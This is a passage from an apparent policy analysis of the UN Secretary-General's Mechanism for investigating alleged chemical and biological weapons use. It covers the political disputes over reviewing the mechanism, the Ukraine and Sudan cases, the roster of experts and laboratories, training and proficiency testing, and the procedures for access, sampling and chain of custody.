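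The paragraph on invitations largely restated what BWC members had already agreed, but the one on reports from BWC members would have changed a great deal. Almost every UN member belongs to the BWC, and under Article VI complaints go to the Security Council. A government reporting an anthrax attack would have lost its direct route to the Secretary-General and would have had to persuade the Council, where the attacker or its ally might hold a veto.

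The committee rejected the draft. Jakob and colleagues, citing the official record, give the vote as 31 in favour and 67 against, with 63 abstentions, while the UN press release has 63 against and 67 abstentions. The committee also voted separately on five paragraphs and rejected them all. The paragraph on the invitations to the Council received the least support, with 28 votes in favour, 55 against and 65 abstentions.

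The American delegate objected that the draft implied a BWC member would have to report its concerns through the Council. Germany, speaking for the European Union, called the mechanism's independence crucial. Switzerland, which also spoke for Australia and Britain, saw the draft as part of a wider erosion of disarmament instruments. New Zealand, which had introduced the original 1980 resolution, complained that Russia was politicising the issue and giving the Council too large a role.

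Iran's position was more complicated and is the most instructive, because Iran distrusted the Western powers and still concluded that a veto would make things worse. It voted for the draft as a whole because it liked many of the paragraphs, including one that condemned the use of chemical weapons. But according to Jakob and colleagues, it voted against the paragraph on the Security Council because it considered Western countries dominant there and wanted the mechanism to stay independent. Iran's delegate also spoke of American abuse of the Council, and Iran had already blamed the Council's politics for the UN's weak response to Halabja.

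In 2021 Russia proposed a new draft that did not mention the Council and only called for a review of the Guidelines and Procedures. The committee rejected it by 64 votes to 31, and rejected a similar draft in 2022 by 65 to 30, with 77 abstentions each time. Dropping the Council's role gained Russia no votes, which suggests that it was not the only reason states had opposed the 2020 draft. Russia's opponents either thought the rules did not need a review or did not trust Russia to lead one. Abstainers were the largest group in both years, so the votes were not a strong endorsement of the existing rules either.

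Russia also raised the Council's role in papers for BWC meetings in 2021 and 2022, proposing that government experts write guidelines for investigations under Article VI. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) insists that the proposal "in no way calls into question the independent status" of the UNSGM and that the two could complement each other. In 2025, Russia described its aim more broadly to the First Committee, as a BWC mechanism for investigating alleged violations of the convention.

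The UNSGM covers only alleged use, so a state that suspects its neighbour of developing a biological weapon has no expert investigators to call on. The Security Council can already investigate such complaints under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it would be better to agree on procedures in advance than to improvise them during a dispute.

Jakob and colleagues object that a parallel procedure would also cover alleged use, but with different standards and with the Council involved, and that this would politicise investigations. If a state could choose between the Council and the Secretary-General, the new procedure would do limited harm, though an accused government could still exploit any disagreement between two investigations. If BWC members had to use the Council, as in the 2020 draft, the permanent members could block any inquiry into themselves. Russia now says the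 routes would be complementary, but given the 2020 draft, governments have reason to want this in writing.

### Do the rules need updating?

Russia has kept campaigning for a review of the 1989 rules. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that on 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on Secretary-General António Guterres to organise one. The signatories included China, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Venezuela and eight African states. Algeria was the only one that had not signed the *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025), which came from Russia and 16 other states. The group has grown since 2023, when Russia spoke for 13 other states, but it is still smaller than the number of states that voted for the Russian drafts.

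According to the Russian-language summary in NSN's *РФ призвала генсека ООН обновить механизм расследования по химическому оружию*, the signatories argue that science has advanced and the treaty regimes have changed, while only the technical appendices have been updated since December 1990. This is accurate but limited. The experts wrote the main text before the OPCW existed. It treats the chemical weapons treaty as a future event and calls on states to support its conclusion.

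The rules also suit chemical attacks better than biological ones. A nerve agent attack is obvious within minutes, so a decision within a day makes sense. Doctors may not notice anything strange about a disease for weeks, and the Secretary-General could then cite the delay as a reason not to investigate.

A further argument is that most states had no part in writing the guidelines, although the six experts who wrote them heard other governments at three informal meetings. Of those who would apply the guidelines, Western states supplied 250 of the 637 qualified experts on the roster in November 2024 and 47 of the 92 laboratories. An accused non-Western government may doubt that it will get a fair hearing.

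China has also argued for revising the mechanism. On an undated page written in 2009 or later, its Foreign Ministry said the mechanism "cannot meet the demands of the new situation" and that any update should draw widely on the views of member states. The ministry wanted investigations to be as unintrusive as possible, which the 1989 text already recommends. It also wanted the mechanism to apply only to alleged use by sovereign states.

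This last change would seriously weaken the mechanism. Mozambique's complaint in 1992 was against a rebel movement, so under China's principle the UN would have had to turn it down. The principle would also exclude terrorist attacks, although investigators often cannot tell at the start whether a government was responsible. China's more recent position is milder. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The UN Secretary General's Mechanism on Investigation of Alleged Use* (2024) supports discussing improvements to the guidelines and notes that China has nominated experts and laboratories and ran two test exercises for the laboratories, in 2022 and 2024.

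Opponents of a review reply that the guidelines are general enough to apply to situations the drafters did not foresee, and that investigators used them successfully in Syria and in a large exercise in 2022 that simulated a biological attack. The UN has also adapted without reopening the text, by revising the appendices and signing separate agreements with the OPCW, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health.

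Some states have also argued that only the Secretary-General may start a revision. This is their weakest argument. The guidelines leave the initiative to him but allow him to take account of states' views, and the Assembly encouraged him to update the text in 2006, so asking him again would not be improper.

The better reason for caution is that a review would let every state reopen settled points, including who may trigger an investigation and whether the Council must approve it. The Assembly endorsed the present text without a vote, so no government can easily disown it. A review might end without agreement, leaving supporters of the current rules to defend a text that the UN itself had declared out of date. Changing the appendices again would be much less risky and could probably solve the problem with slow-moving diseases.

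Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

### Why nobody has used it since 2013

All but four UN members (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) belong to the CWC and can take allegations of chemical weapons use to the OPCW. In November 2026 Ukraine sent OPCW members a report alleging 14,000 cases of Russian forces using toxic chemicals and riot-control agents. Russia denies using them. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, 34 countries and the European Union responded by asking for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW. They did not ask for a UNSGM mission.

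This leaves biological weapons, which have very rarely been used in attacks. The most prominent recent accusations, which Russia made in 2022 against the United States and Ukraine over Ukrainian laboratories, did not concern an attack. Jakob and colleagues describe the accusations as a disinformation campaign without credible evidence. UN News' *Ukraine* (2022), a May article on a Council meeting about the claims, likewise reported in its headline that there was no trace of a secret weapons programme.

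After the consultative meeting under Article V settled nothing, Russia proposed a Security Council resolution that would have set up an investigative commission. According to the Kyiv Post, Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

The resolution failed because it received two votes in favour, and a Council resolution requires nine. Had Russia persuaded seven more members, the three Western powers would have defeated it by veto, and the United States would have blocked an investigation into itself. Russia could also veto a resolution to investigate its own conduct.

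The proposed commission would have consisted of all fifteen members of the Council, so Russia, the accuser, would have investigated the case together with the United States, one of the accused. The reported text did not require any of the investigators to know any microbiology. A UNSGM team would have been far more credible, but the complaint fell outside its mandate.

### Sudan

Sudan is a harder case because the allegation is of use. The army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024 and imposed sanctions. In September 2026 American newspapers reported on documents and messages that they said pointed to a secret chemical weapons programme in the army. A committee set up by the government reported no evidence of chemical contamination in the material it assessed.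 MyJoyOnline's *UN says it could investigate Sudan chemical weapons allegations if given mandate* reports that the OPCW says it is monitoring the allegations. The article found no independent international investigation that had established who, if anyone, used such weapons.

Sudan denies the allegations. In June 2026 its ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that nobody had presented evidence, and he regarded the matter as one for the OPCW, according to the Sudanese state news agency's account in allAfrica's *Sudan's UN Envoy Refutes Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). In July another Sudanese diplomat said that the United States had given no proof to the OPCW or to Sudan's embassy, and he recalled earlier American claims about weapons programmes that had proved unfounded (allAfrica's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). This is a fair challenge,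 because a government that has imposed sanctions based on its evidence should be able to show some of it to inspectors.

Sudan's treatment of other investigators weakens its position. The UN Human Rights Council has a separate fact-finding mission for the country, and its chairman, Mohamed Chande Othman, said in September that it was ready to look into the chemical allegations. Sudan has refused to let the mission in, arguing that its own commission is sufficient and that several international bodies are already examining the war. Othman called these arguments weak, according to The National's *UN's Sudan fact-finding mission blasts SAF-aligned government’s ‘weak’ argument for denying access* (2026).

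On 21 September Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said the UN would investigate "should we be given a mandate" (Harisi 2026, *UN ready to investigate use of chemical weapons in Sudan civil war*). The General Assembly had already given the Secretary-General a standing mandate in 1987, but he lacked the report from a member state needed to use it. Dujarric may have meant that the UN was waiting for such a report, or he may have been referring to its practice of leaving chemical cases to the OPCW when the country belongs to the CWC, as Sudan does.

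No state is known to have made a formal request by the end of November 2026. The United States is the obvious candidate, since it claims to have the evidence. But it would probably have to share intelligence with a UN team that might not reach the same conclusion, and it has already imposed sanctions without a UN investigation. Other governments can say that the OPCW should handle the matter. Diplomatic pressure has also been applied there. Matiashe (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*, that African states had left Sudan out of their latest line-up for the OPCW's Executive Council.

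A request would still face the same problems as the cases before 1993. Sudan's government could refuse entry, and the Secretary-General could decline because the alleged attacks of 2024 are now so old. But he could send doctors to examine Sudanese refugees in neighbouring countries, which the guidelines provide for. The chance of finding anything falls with every month that no government requests an investigation.

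The veto cannot explain why nobody has used the mechanism since 2013, because no Council vote stood between a member state and the Secretary-General.

### Outbreaks that nobody can explain

Biological cases also make it harder to know when to ask for an investigation. A state has to report possible use of a weapon and provide supporting information. But bacteria and viruses occur naturally, so finding one in a patient does not show that anyone released it. Investigators look for unusual signs, such as a disease in the wrong region or season, an unexpected age group among the sick, or a strain that resists treatments that normally work. Collecting this evidence takes the kind of investigation the state is asking for.

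COVID-19 illustrates the gap. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped in a laboratory accident, but nobody seriously alleges a deliberate attack. The outbreak therefore never came within the UNSGM's mandate, even though it killed more than seven million people and its origin caused bitter disputes between governments. A 2024 WHO framework provides guidance for countries studying the origins of outbreaks, but it excludes deliberate release from laboratories and does not set up an international team of investigators.

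The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to fill this gap. As Jakob and colleagues describe it, a multinational team based in the Secretary-General's office would deploy quickly to find the source of a serious outbreak if a first WHO inquiry had left it unclear. The team would investigate more intensively than an ordinary WHO mission. A state would need less evidence to trigger the mechanism than to trigger the UNSGM, though NTI wants the threshold high enough to exclude frivolous requests.

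The proposal's main advantage is that a government could ask where a disease came from without alleging that anyone had used a weapon. This would make it easier to ask early, while samples and patients' memories are fresh. The host government might also be more willing to let the team in, because it would not be responding to an accusation.

That advantage may disappear in a real crisis. If a rival state requests an investigation of an outbreak near a military laboratory, the host will take it as an accusation whatever the procedure is called. The host would also have reason to resist because the team could discover an embarrassing accident even if there had been no attack. If the findings pointed to a weapon, somebody would have to decide whether to hand the case to the UNSGM, with its higher threshold, or let the first team finish.

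Jakob and colleagues agree that the gap exists but think the proposal's political, institutional, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion. Access is the hardest of these problems. A lower threshold would make it easier to request a team but would not give the team a stronger right to enter, and China was at least partly opaque about the origin of COVID-19 even when nobody was accusing it of an attack.

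## The roster of experts and laboratories

When the Secretary-General decides to investigate, he picks the team and the laboratories from a confidential roster. In July 2026 it held 649 qualified experts for fieldwork, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to that month's issue of *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), UNODA's newsletter for people on the roster.

### How names get onto the list

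UNODA sends every UN mission in New York an annual note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, asking for new names and corrections to old ones. Governments can reply at any time. Only governments can nominate scientists and laboratories, using standard forms that cover qualifications, experience, skills and contact details. The UN should then agree with the nominating government on how to reach its nominees directly, since a 48-hour deadline leaves no time for letters between ministries.

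The annual letters also show which skills UNODA is short of. Appendix IV of the Guidelines and Procedures names mostly scientific and medical fields, such as microbiology, toxicology, epidemiology and plant health. In December 2019, UNODA particularly wanted specialists in managing evidence, police officers trained in forensics and interviewing, and paramedics (UNODA 2019). In 2024 it again asked for interviewers and law enforcement officers, along with crime scene photographers and experts on plant pests, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Governments apparently nominate scientists more readily than trained interviewers.

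Nominated experts may not be available when needed, so UNODA runs an annual call-out exercise to test how quickly experts and laboratories respond, most recently in September 2025, according to the January issue of UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Governments can ask for their own nominees' results. UNODA's account does not give an overall response rate, which would be a better measure of readiness than the length of the list. The number of qualified experts fell from 660 in December 2025 to 649 in July 2026, while UNODA was asking people to update their details. The drop is an improvement if governments were removing nominees who had retired or changed jobs.

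### What the people and laboratories do

Expert consultants can influence both the choice of investigators and how the Secretary-General interprets their findings, without visiting the site. Under the 1989 guidelines, they help the Secretary-General judge nominees' qualifications, organise tests for the laboratories, and recommend experts and laboratories for a particular case. After the investigation team returns, they can review its report and give the Secretary-General their own conclusions on whether anyone used a weapon. UNODA scheduled a pilot orientation workshop for consultants in Geneva in September 2026.

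The Secretary-General appoints qualified experts to a mission directly. They have the legal immunities of experts working for the UN, and the UN should also give them the money and resources they need to keep their "freedom of action and judgement". Until the final report comes out, they may reveal what they learn only with the Secretary-General's permission. Any member who disagrees with the rest of the team may include a personal view in the report. These rules give experts some protection against pressure from the governments that nominated them, although many will go home to jobs in those governments' institutes or armed forces.

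The laboratories identify the agent in a sample, its impurities and its breakdown products. They may also have to examine munitions or identify unknown substances. Under the guidelines, they should note anything that might reveal where an agent came from. Until the final report is published, their staff may give results only to people the Secretary-General has designated.

UNODA publishes the number of nominations from each region but not the nominees' names or nationalities. Jakob and colleagues say this is for security reasons and because some member states asked for it. The secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to threaten or bribe likely investigators in advance. It also prevents journalists and other governments from checking the list for weak candidates or for people whose previous work would compromise them.

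### Does the roster look neutral?

The regional figures are therefore the main public evidence of the roster's balance. The table gives UNODA's November 2024 breakdown, as reproduced by Jakob and colleagues, with each region's share of the category, followed by the later totals.

| Regional group | Qualified experts | Expert consultants | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 111 (17%) | 23 (18%) | 7 (8%) |
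| Asia and the Pacific | 133 (21%) | 24 (19%) | 21 (23%) |
| Eastern Europe | 96 (15%) | 13 (10%) | 16 (17%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47 (7%) | 10 (8%) | 1 (1%) |
| Western Europe and others | 250 (39%) | 59 (46%) | 47 (51%) |
| **Total, November 2024** | **637** | **129** | **92** |
| **Total, December 2025** | **660** | **131** | **97** |
| **Total, July 2026** | **649** | **139** | **102** |

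Sixty-five states nominated at least one qualified expert, and 32 nominated at least one laboratory. The Western group, which includes Canada, Australia and the United States, has about 15 per cent of the UN's members but supplied more than half of the laboratories, while Latin America and the Caribbean, with about 17 per cent, supplied one. Africa looks better represented among the qualified experts, with 111, but they all came from eight of its 54 countries.

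UNODA reports progress in diversifying the network, so some of the ten laboratories added to the total by July 2026 may well be from outside the West. Even if all ten were non-Western, the Western share would still be 46 per cent, unless Western governments had withdrawn some of their laboratories.

A Secretary-General can easily pick a regionally mixed field team from a list with 387 non-Western experts. A regional mix is harder to achieve with laboratories. He sends samples to two and keeps a third in reserve. If he drew the two at random from the 2024 list, both would be Western about one time in four. He can avoid that by choosing deliberately, but only if a suitable non-Western laboratory handles the agent and can start at once. He would have little choice for diseases that affect only animals or plants, because few laboratories of any nationality on the roster cover them.

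The roster's imbalance does not show that the results would be biased. In 1984 Swedish and Swiss laboratories found mustard gas in the Iranian samples even though Washington favoured Iraq. But an accused government can cast doubt on the results without proving bias if it persuades undecided states that its rivals did the testing, and the roster makes that easier than it should be. Adding good laboratories in Africa and Latin America would help more than adding more Western experts.

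### Training people who have never met

Jakob and colleagues date the first UNSGM training courses to 2009, almost twenty years after the General Assembly endorsed the guidelines. For years, governments ran courses largely as they saw fit. UNODA standardised them in 2022, and under its current catalogue, every qualified expert is expected to take a basic course and a UN course on working safely in the field.

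The basic course has become quite thorough. In July 2026, 16 experts from 11 countries spent two weeks at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases in Johannesburg, studying the investigation rules, protective measures, sampling, chain of custody and interviewing. They finished by planning a mock investigation, collecting samples, questioning witnesses and writing a situation report. The separate safety course covers radio communication, road travel, first aid and what to do if taken captive.

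But the courses are small. The one in Johannesburg was the seventh basic course since 2022. If the others were of similar size, about 110 people have taken one, or roughly a sixth of the current number of qualified experts. At that rate it would take more than 20 years to train everybody once, and people keep joining and leaving the roster. Some experts had already trained before 2022, and UNODA held its first refresher course in October 2025, mainly for those whose basic training was more than five years old. Some qualifications need renewing sooner, such as the certificate for shipping infectious material by air, which lasts two years.

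One investigation needs only a few of the UN's 649 trained experts, but they must be healthy, available that week and acceptable to the host state. UNODA has not published how many of its trained experts can leave at short notice, so the size of the roster is a poor guide to how quickly a full team could set off.

### The exercises in Germany

Germany has hosted two large field exercises, called capstone exercises, to find out whether experts from the roster who don't know each other can work together. In 2014 the organisers tried a design proposed by Denmark. Small teams from different countries, whose members had already worked together, each took on a specific task in the investigation. The organisers later discarded the design as unfeasible.

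A ready-made team works well together but would be hard to use, because several of its members must be free at the same time and the host state might object to one country's team doing all the sampling. Ordinary rostered experts are easier to replace individually.

In the second exercise, planned for 2020 and 2022 and ending with a full-scale simulation in Berlin, the head of mission and a core team instead formed the working groups from whichever experts had been chosen. This is closer to what a real mission leader would have to do, and it depends more on training, because the experts must already share the same procedures when they arrive.

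Jakob and colleagues regard the exercise as evidence that the mechanism works, but the evaluators found gaps. The roster needed more people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis, and training needed to be more consistent. The exercises also showed that missions should prepare in more detail for public health or police investigations of the same incident.

Canada had meanwhile written operating procedures for mission planning, safety, confidentiality and sampling. Participants used some of them in the exercise, and UNODA has since turned them into practice notes for its courses. The 2024 request for interviewers and law enforcement officers suggests that the shortage of people with those skills has been harder to fix. UNODA scheduled its next test, a pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

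The organisers of an exercise know when it will start, nobody is trying to discredit the result, and the host government wants it to succeed. Capstone exercises are good evidence that experts can learn the procedures, but not that they could carry them out when the host government is hostile.

### Testing the laboratories

Because governments might nominate laboratories of uneven quality, the 1989 guidelines call for the Secretary-General to organise comparison tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same samples. His consultants would use the results to judge how well each laboratory detects known agents and unfamiliar poisons. They may show their overall assessment only to him, but a government that suspects a mistake can ask for a summary of the conclusions about its own laboratory.

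No one ran a comparison test designed specifically for the UNSGM until 2017, according to Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025). Since 2015, the Swiss laboratory has hosted an annual workshop where laboratories compare methods and agree on how to report results. The organisers started the series because the 2014 exercise showed that the mechanism would benefit from an organised network of laboratories.

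Germany has run most of the testing since then, through a project called RefBio at the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), its public health institute. The German foreign ministry pays for it, according to RKI's *RefBio* (2019). The project sends laboratories samples of bacteria, viruses and toxins and will run until 2027. Denmark, Sweden and Germany have also organised "dry lab" exercises, in which participants analyse genetic sequence data on computers without handling germs. China's two exercises used physical samples. All these exercises are also open to laboratories outside the roster.

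According to Spiez Laboratory, participants were very good at identifying the agent but still had trouble identifying the exact strain. The hardest samples contained little of the agent and a lot of other material. The strain matters because it might link an outbreak to a laboratory or help rule one out, which identifying the agent alone cannot do.

The organisers also plan to make future tests harder by no longer revealing the target agent. Laboratories that did well when they knew the agent have not yet shown that they could do as well in a real case, when they might not know it. The published summaries therefore give reasonable grounds for confidence in the laboratories' work on known agents, but much less for confidence in their ability to trace the source of an attack.

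A laboratory can be on the roster without a contract, but before it receives a real sample, it has to sign a technical arrangement with the UN covering transport, handling, secrecy and what happens to leftover material. Signing might involve several levels of government, and the workshop participants expected to have only a few days for it. Swiss and American experts presented a draft template in 2025 to speed this up. It would also help if governments agreed on the main terms before an incident.

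### How this differs from the OPCW's system

Laboratories on the roster do not have to be accredited or reach a common pass mark, although the Spiez workshops have concluded that accreditation is desirable. OPCW-designated laboratories, by contrast, must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests and keep passing them to stay fully designated. A government that disputes one of their results therefore cannot plausibly claim that nobody checked the laboratory's competence.

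The OPCW's trial test for toxins shows how demanding such a system can be. Between August 2024 and March 2025, laboratories had to find saxitoxin, a nerve poison that can contaminate shellfish, in apple juice and a liquid for growing algae. The samples contained 40 billionths of a gram of the toxin per millilitre. Participants had to use at least two techniques and report within 15 days.

Twenty-three of the 27 laboratories passed (85 per cent, though the Spiez report gives 88). The other four reported false positives. In a real investigation, a false positive could lead the UN to announce that someone had used a poison when nobody had.

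The UNSGM sends samples to two laboratories, which is a good safeguard against this. If each laboratory had the false-positive rate found in that trial and they made mistakes independently, both would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and they would make the same mistake less often than that. But laboratories that share a faulty method or reference sample can make the same mistake, so they still need regular testing.

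No organisation equivalent to the OPCW certifies laboratories for bacteria and viruses. The OPCW's system would be hard to copy in full, because a laboratory that is excellent at identifying anthrax may have little experience with Ebola or a disease of wheat. Separate pass marks for different groups of agents would be more useful than a single certificate, and RefBio's tests already provide a basis for them.

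### Money and staff

The UN pays for what an investigation team needs, but keeping the roster ready depends mostly on donations. In 2022, donations from Canada, Japan, the European Union and others allowed UNODA to cover all or part of the cost of training, according to the Global Partnership's *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2022). The partnership is a group of governments and organisations that funds work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

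In its July 2026 newsletter, UNODA thanked Canada, Germany, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom. The UK had given an additional $847,500 that March, and Canada and the UK together financed much of the year's programme. South Africa has hosted five of the seven basic courses.

UNODA lists only five people on its UNSGM team, one of whom heads the whole Weapons of Mass Destruction Branch. They look after nearly 900 roster entries as well as the training and the government briefings.

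In January 2026 UNODA warned that its partners' financial difficulties had made that year's funding less predictable and might reduce its activities. UNODA still held three courses in the months up to July, compared with four in the second half of 2025. The team cannot plan very far ahead because each course depends on finding a donor.

Western governments provide much of the money, which makes it easier still for an accused state to call the mechanism a Western project. The obvious remedy is for other governments to contribute more, as South Africa does with its courses and China has done with its laboratory exercises. Funding the preparations from the UN's regular budget would spread the cost more evenly, but governments that distrust the mechanism could then use budget negotiations to weaken it.

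### Should the UN keep a permanent team?

The proposal to give the mechanism a standing core capacity for biological cases comes under Action 10 of *Securing Our Common Future*, the disarmament agenda Guterres published in 2018. According to UNODA, Action 10 concerns the UN's readiness to investigate alleged biological attacks. The core could range from a few permanent planners and evidence specialists to an inspectorate with its own equipment.

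The training figures give supporters of a permanent team a good argument. Its members would practise together every month, whereas a rostered expert might take one course and then wait years for a call. They could also keep equipment packed, maintain contracts with laboratories and remember what went wrong last time. Åke Sellström, who led the Syria mission, has argued for "continuously cultivating new expertise" in chemistry, biology, forensics and criminal investigation, which is easier for an organisation with permanent staff. Because the UN would employ them, team members would also have less reason to worry about their home governments.

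The strongest objection to a full inspectorate is that it would have little to inspect. The OPCW's inspectors regularly check declared chemical sites, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections. Biologists who spent ten years waiting for an attack might fall behind in a fast-moving field, while rostered experts stay current through their ordinary jobs. A permanent team would still need the roster, because no small group could cover human, animal and plant diseases as well as toxins.

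The politics are difficult too. Jakob and colleagues say that many non-aligned members of the BWC have long played down the UNSGM, presumably because strengthening it might weaken the case for a legally binding agreement to reinforce the convention. Trying to create a new inspectorate could also reopen the dispute with Russia over who controls investigations.

A standing team would help least with access. It could be ready to leave sooner, but in 2013 it would have had to wait for Syria's consent, as the rostered team did.

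A small permanent staff is much easier to defend than a standing inspectorate. The UN set up its internal task force after the Syria mission because departments had needed to share information better, and under the guidelines the Secretary-General is already supposed to identify core teams of experts in advance. Permanently funding a mission planner, an evidence manager, a laboratory coordinator and a training manager would preserve the knowledge most easily lost between investigations. They could do useful work even if nobody ever reported an attack, and the Secretary-General would still choose scientists from the roster to suit each case.

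## Access, sampling and laboratory testing

Once the Secretary-General decides to investigate, he has to assemble a team and get permission for it to enter the country where the attack allegedly happened. The 48-hour target for departure leaves no time to do one after the other, so under the 1989 guidelines he starts negotiating access immediately, while the team members travel to an assembly point, collect their equipment and read what the reporting state has sent.

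A UN team can be ready by the second day and then wait months for the host state to grant access, as the Syria team did in 2013. The experts can use the wait to plan. Under UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, they assess the dangers of the mission and agree with the laboratories what to sample, how much to take and how to preserve it. They also plan the interviews and settle the chain of command.

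The UN also needs the help of other governments, because the samples have to leave the host state and may cross another country on the way to the laboratories. Customs officers who open a box of contaminated soil can ruin it as evidence and poison themselves. The UN therefore asks every state on the route to let the samples through uninspected, and records the terms in an exchange of letters. With three laboratories in three foreign countries, at least four governments have to agree. The guidelines provide for the UN to make these arrangements with the laboratories' governments in advance, so that during a crisis it has to negotiate only with the host and any transit states.

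### What the UN asks of the host state

All member states "should" grant a team rapid access to the site if the Secretary-General requests it. The host state should also protect and transport the experts, find interpreters if the team has none, and provide a secure place to work. It should find the victims and let the team examine them, read their medical files and talk to their doctors. Its officials should not press the experts for political statements.

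Before the team arrives, the Secretary-General asks the host government to guard the site, leave bomb fragments and stained soil where they are, and keep any blood, urine or post-mortem samples its doctors have taken. This is reasonable when the host is the victim, but if the government has gassed one of its own towns, the request gives the attacker control of the evidence. The team can best reduce the risk of tampering by arriving early and collecting its own samples.

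In return, the host may send an observer with the team and receive duplicates of the samples, as long as neither gets in the way of the investigation. The experts must respect local law and work as unintrusively as they can. The duplicates let an honest host have its own laboratory check the UN's results. If a dishonest host falsely claims that its duplicate was clean, the UN's sealed samples can be tested again.

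The 1989 text says the experts should be able to move freely, as far as this is necessary and feasible, and to interview anyone they think they need. But UNODA's later appendices allow the host to control access to sensitive areas and information, and advise planners to consider the host's consent when they arrange interviews. A government could therefore admit a team, keep it out of an artillery depot central to the allegation, and still claim to have cooperated. The experts could only describe the restriction in their report.

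Friction can arise even when the host asked for the investigation. Jakob and colleagues point out that local police or health officials may be investigating the same incident and want the same samples and witnesses. They expect the host to be more reluctant, and negotiations to take longer, when another country made the request.

### If the host refuses

A host government can refuse access. The wording is that states "should be called upon not to refuse", which does not oblige them to consent. The guidelines set no penalty for refusal and give the UN no right to enter without consent.

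A government that refuses access damages its reputation, because the Secretary-General reports the refusal to every member state. Other governments will probably suspect that it has something to hide. They should not treat the refusal as proof, because the governments accused of yellow rain attacks also refused, and the yellow spots were probably bee droppings. A guilty government will usually prefer criticism for refusing to a report confirming that it used sarin.

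The Secretary-General can then look for evidence outside the country, which the guidelines call a near-site investigation. The drafters had neighbouring countries in mind, where refugees are most likely to be. They also expected teams to work in other states where necessary, so teams can visit hospitals further away if the government there agrees. Dominguez's visits to Iranian patients in Europe in 1985 are the model.

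Doctors can establish from a refugee's skin, lungs and blood that mustard gas injured him, but not which village he was in when it happened. For that, investigators depend on what he and his neighbours remember, which they can test by questioning people who fled by different routes. If strangers in separate camps describe the same aircraft on the same morning, and doctors find the same injuries, the team has quite strong evidence of an attack, though it still lacks physical evidence from the site, such as a crater or soil samples.

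Witnesses may speak more freely abroad than at home with an official nearby. But the neighbouring state may be at war with the accused government and may choose which refugees the team meets. Anything the refugees bring, such as leaves or a shell fragment, has already passed through many hands.

### Collecting evidence at the site

Once a team gets in, it meets local officials to settle where it will go and whom it will see, and it may also talk to international organisations already working in the country. It then has to show that it has found the right place. The drafters wanted teams to carry equipment that would give exact coordinates, but the team in Mozambique had none in 1992, three years after the guidelines were written.

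The experts survey the area before they concentrate on particular spots. They use detectors to see how far any contamination extends, and look at craters, dead animals and damaged plants. The 1989 appendices advise collecting stained or discoloured soil, leaves with droplets or powder on them, water from pools where animals have died, and casualties' clothing and gas masks. A bomb disposal unit should make any unexploded weapon safe before anyone samples it. The current appendices replace most of this advice with internationally recognised sampling protocols, and planners ask the laboratories how much material to collect.

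Samples from people can include blood and urine, and tissue from the dead. They connect the chemical to the injuries, which soil samples alone cannot do. The team should also collect control samples from clean ground nearby and from unexposed people or animals. If the control soil contains the same chemical, its source may be a farmer's pesticide.

The most valuable samples are those that team members collect themselves and never let out of their custody. A jar of soil from a local doctor may contain exactly the same poison, but the experts cannot say where it was the day before. The chain of custody starts when they take the sample:

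1. The team gives the sample a code number and records what it is and where and when they took it. For samples from the site, they also note the weather since the attack and any decontamination.
2. In a secure work area, they divide the material into three matching sets, one for each laboratory.
3. They pack the samples, seal them against tampering and chill them without freezing them.
4. A team member or UN official travels with them if possible.
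5. At the laboratory, staff check the seals in the courier's presence and sign a receipt.
6. The laboratory records each step of its work, and the custody record continues until someone destroys the sample.

Each set has two parts. The first mixes possibly contaminated samples with clean controls, and the laboratory cannot tell which is which. The second is material the laboratory knows is clean, which its chemists use to calibrate their instruments. If they report sarin in a hidden control, something went wrong either in the laboratory or earlier, when the team packed the samples.

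Spiez Laboratory notes that prosecutors may use the results years after the UN has published its findings, and that a criminal court may apply stricter standards than a fact-finding mission. Chemists might then need their documentation to explain in court how they kept a sample secure. Securing and documenting samples well at a contaminated site takes practice. According to Spiez Laboratory, 28 rostered experts took INTERPOL's twelve-step course on managing a biological crime scene in 2023. UNODA's *UNSGM experts join training course on biological crime scene management* describes a similar course in Brindisi, Italy, attended by 21 experts from 17 countries.

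### What witnesses can add

The drafters attached a model questionnaire that covers the time before, during and after the attack. The interviewer asks where the witness was standing, which way the wind was blowing, what the cloud looked like, in what order the noises came and which symptoms appeared first. Witnesses who have invented a story will find it hard to agree on such details, and the team can check some of the answers against weather records, craters and medical files.

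The current appendices call for one person to lead each interview and another to take notes. The team records every interview. Interviewers should avoid leading questions, let people describe what they saw, heard or felt, and follow up anything unexpected. They may ask a witness to draw a map of the area or sketch the munition. For a suspected disease attack, they adapt questionnaires from international health organisations, because the victims may have noticed nothing at the time.

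The team promises witnesses confidentiality, but the model report in the same appendices has an annex for interview records. The team could use codes instead of names, though in a small village the details might still identify a nurse or a farmer. The host's observer may accompany the team as long as he doesn't delay or disrupt its work, and the drafters did not require him to leave the room during interviews. A witness is unlikely to accuse the army in front of him, so before the first interview the head of mission should settle with the host whether he may attend.

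### Two laboratories and a third

Two laboratories start work immediately, each on its own set of samples. A third laboratory analyses its set only if their results are inconclusive or contradictory, or if another test is needed for some other reason.

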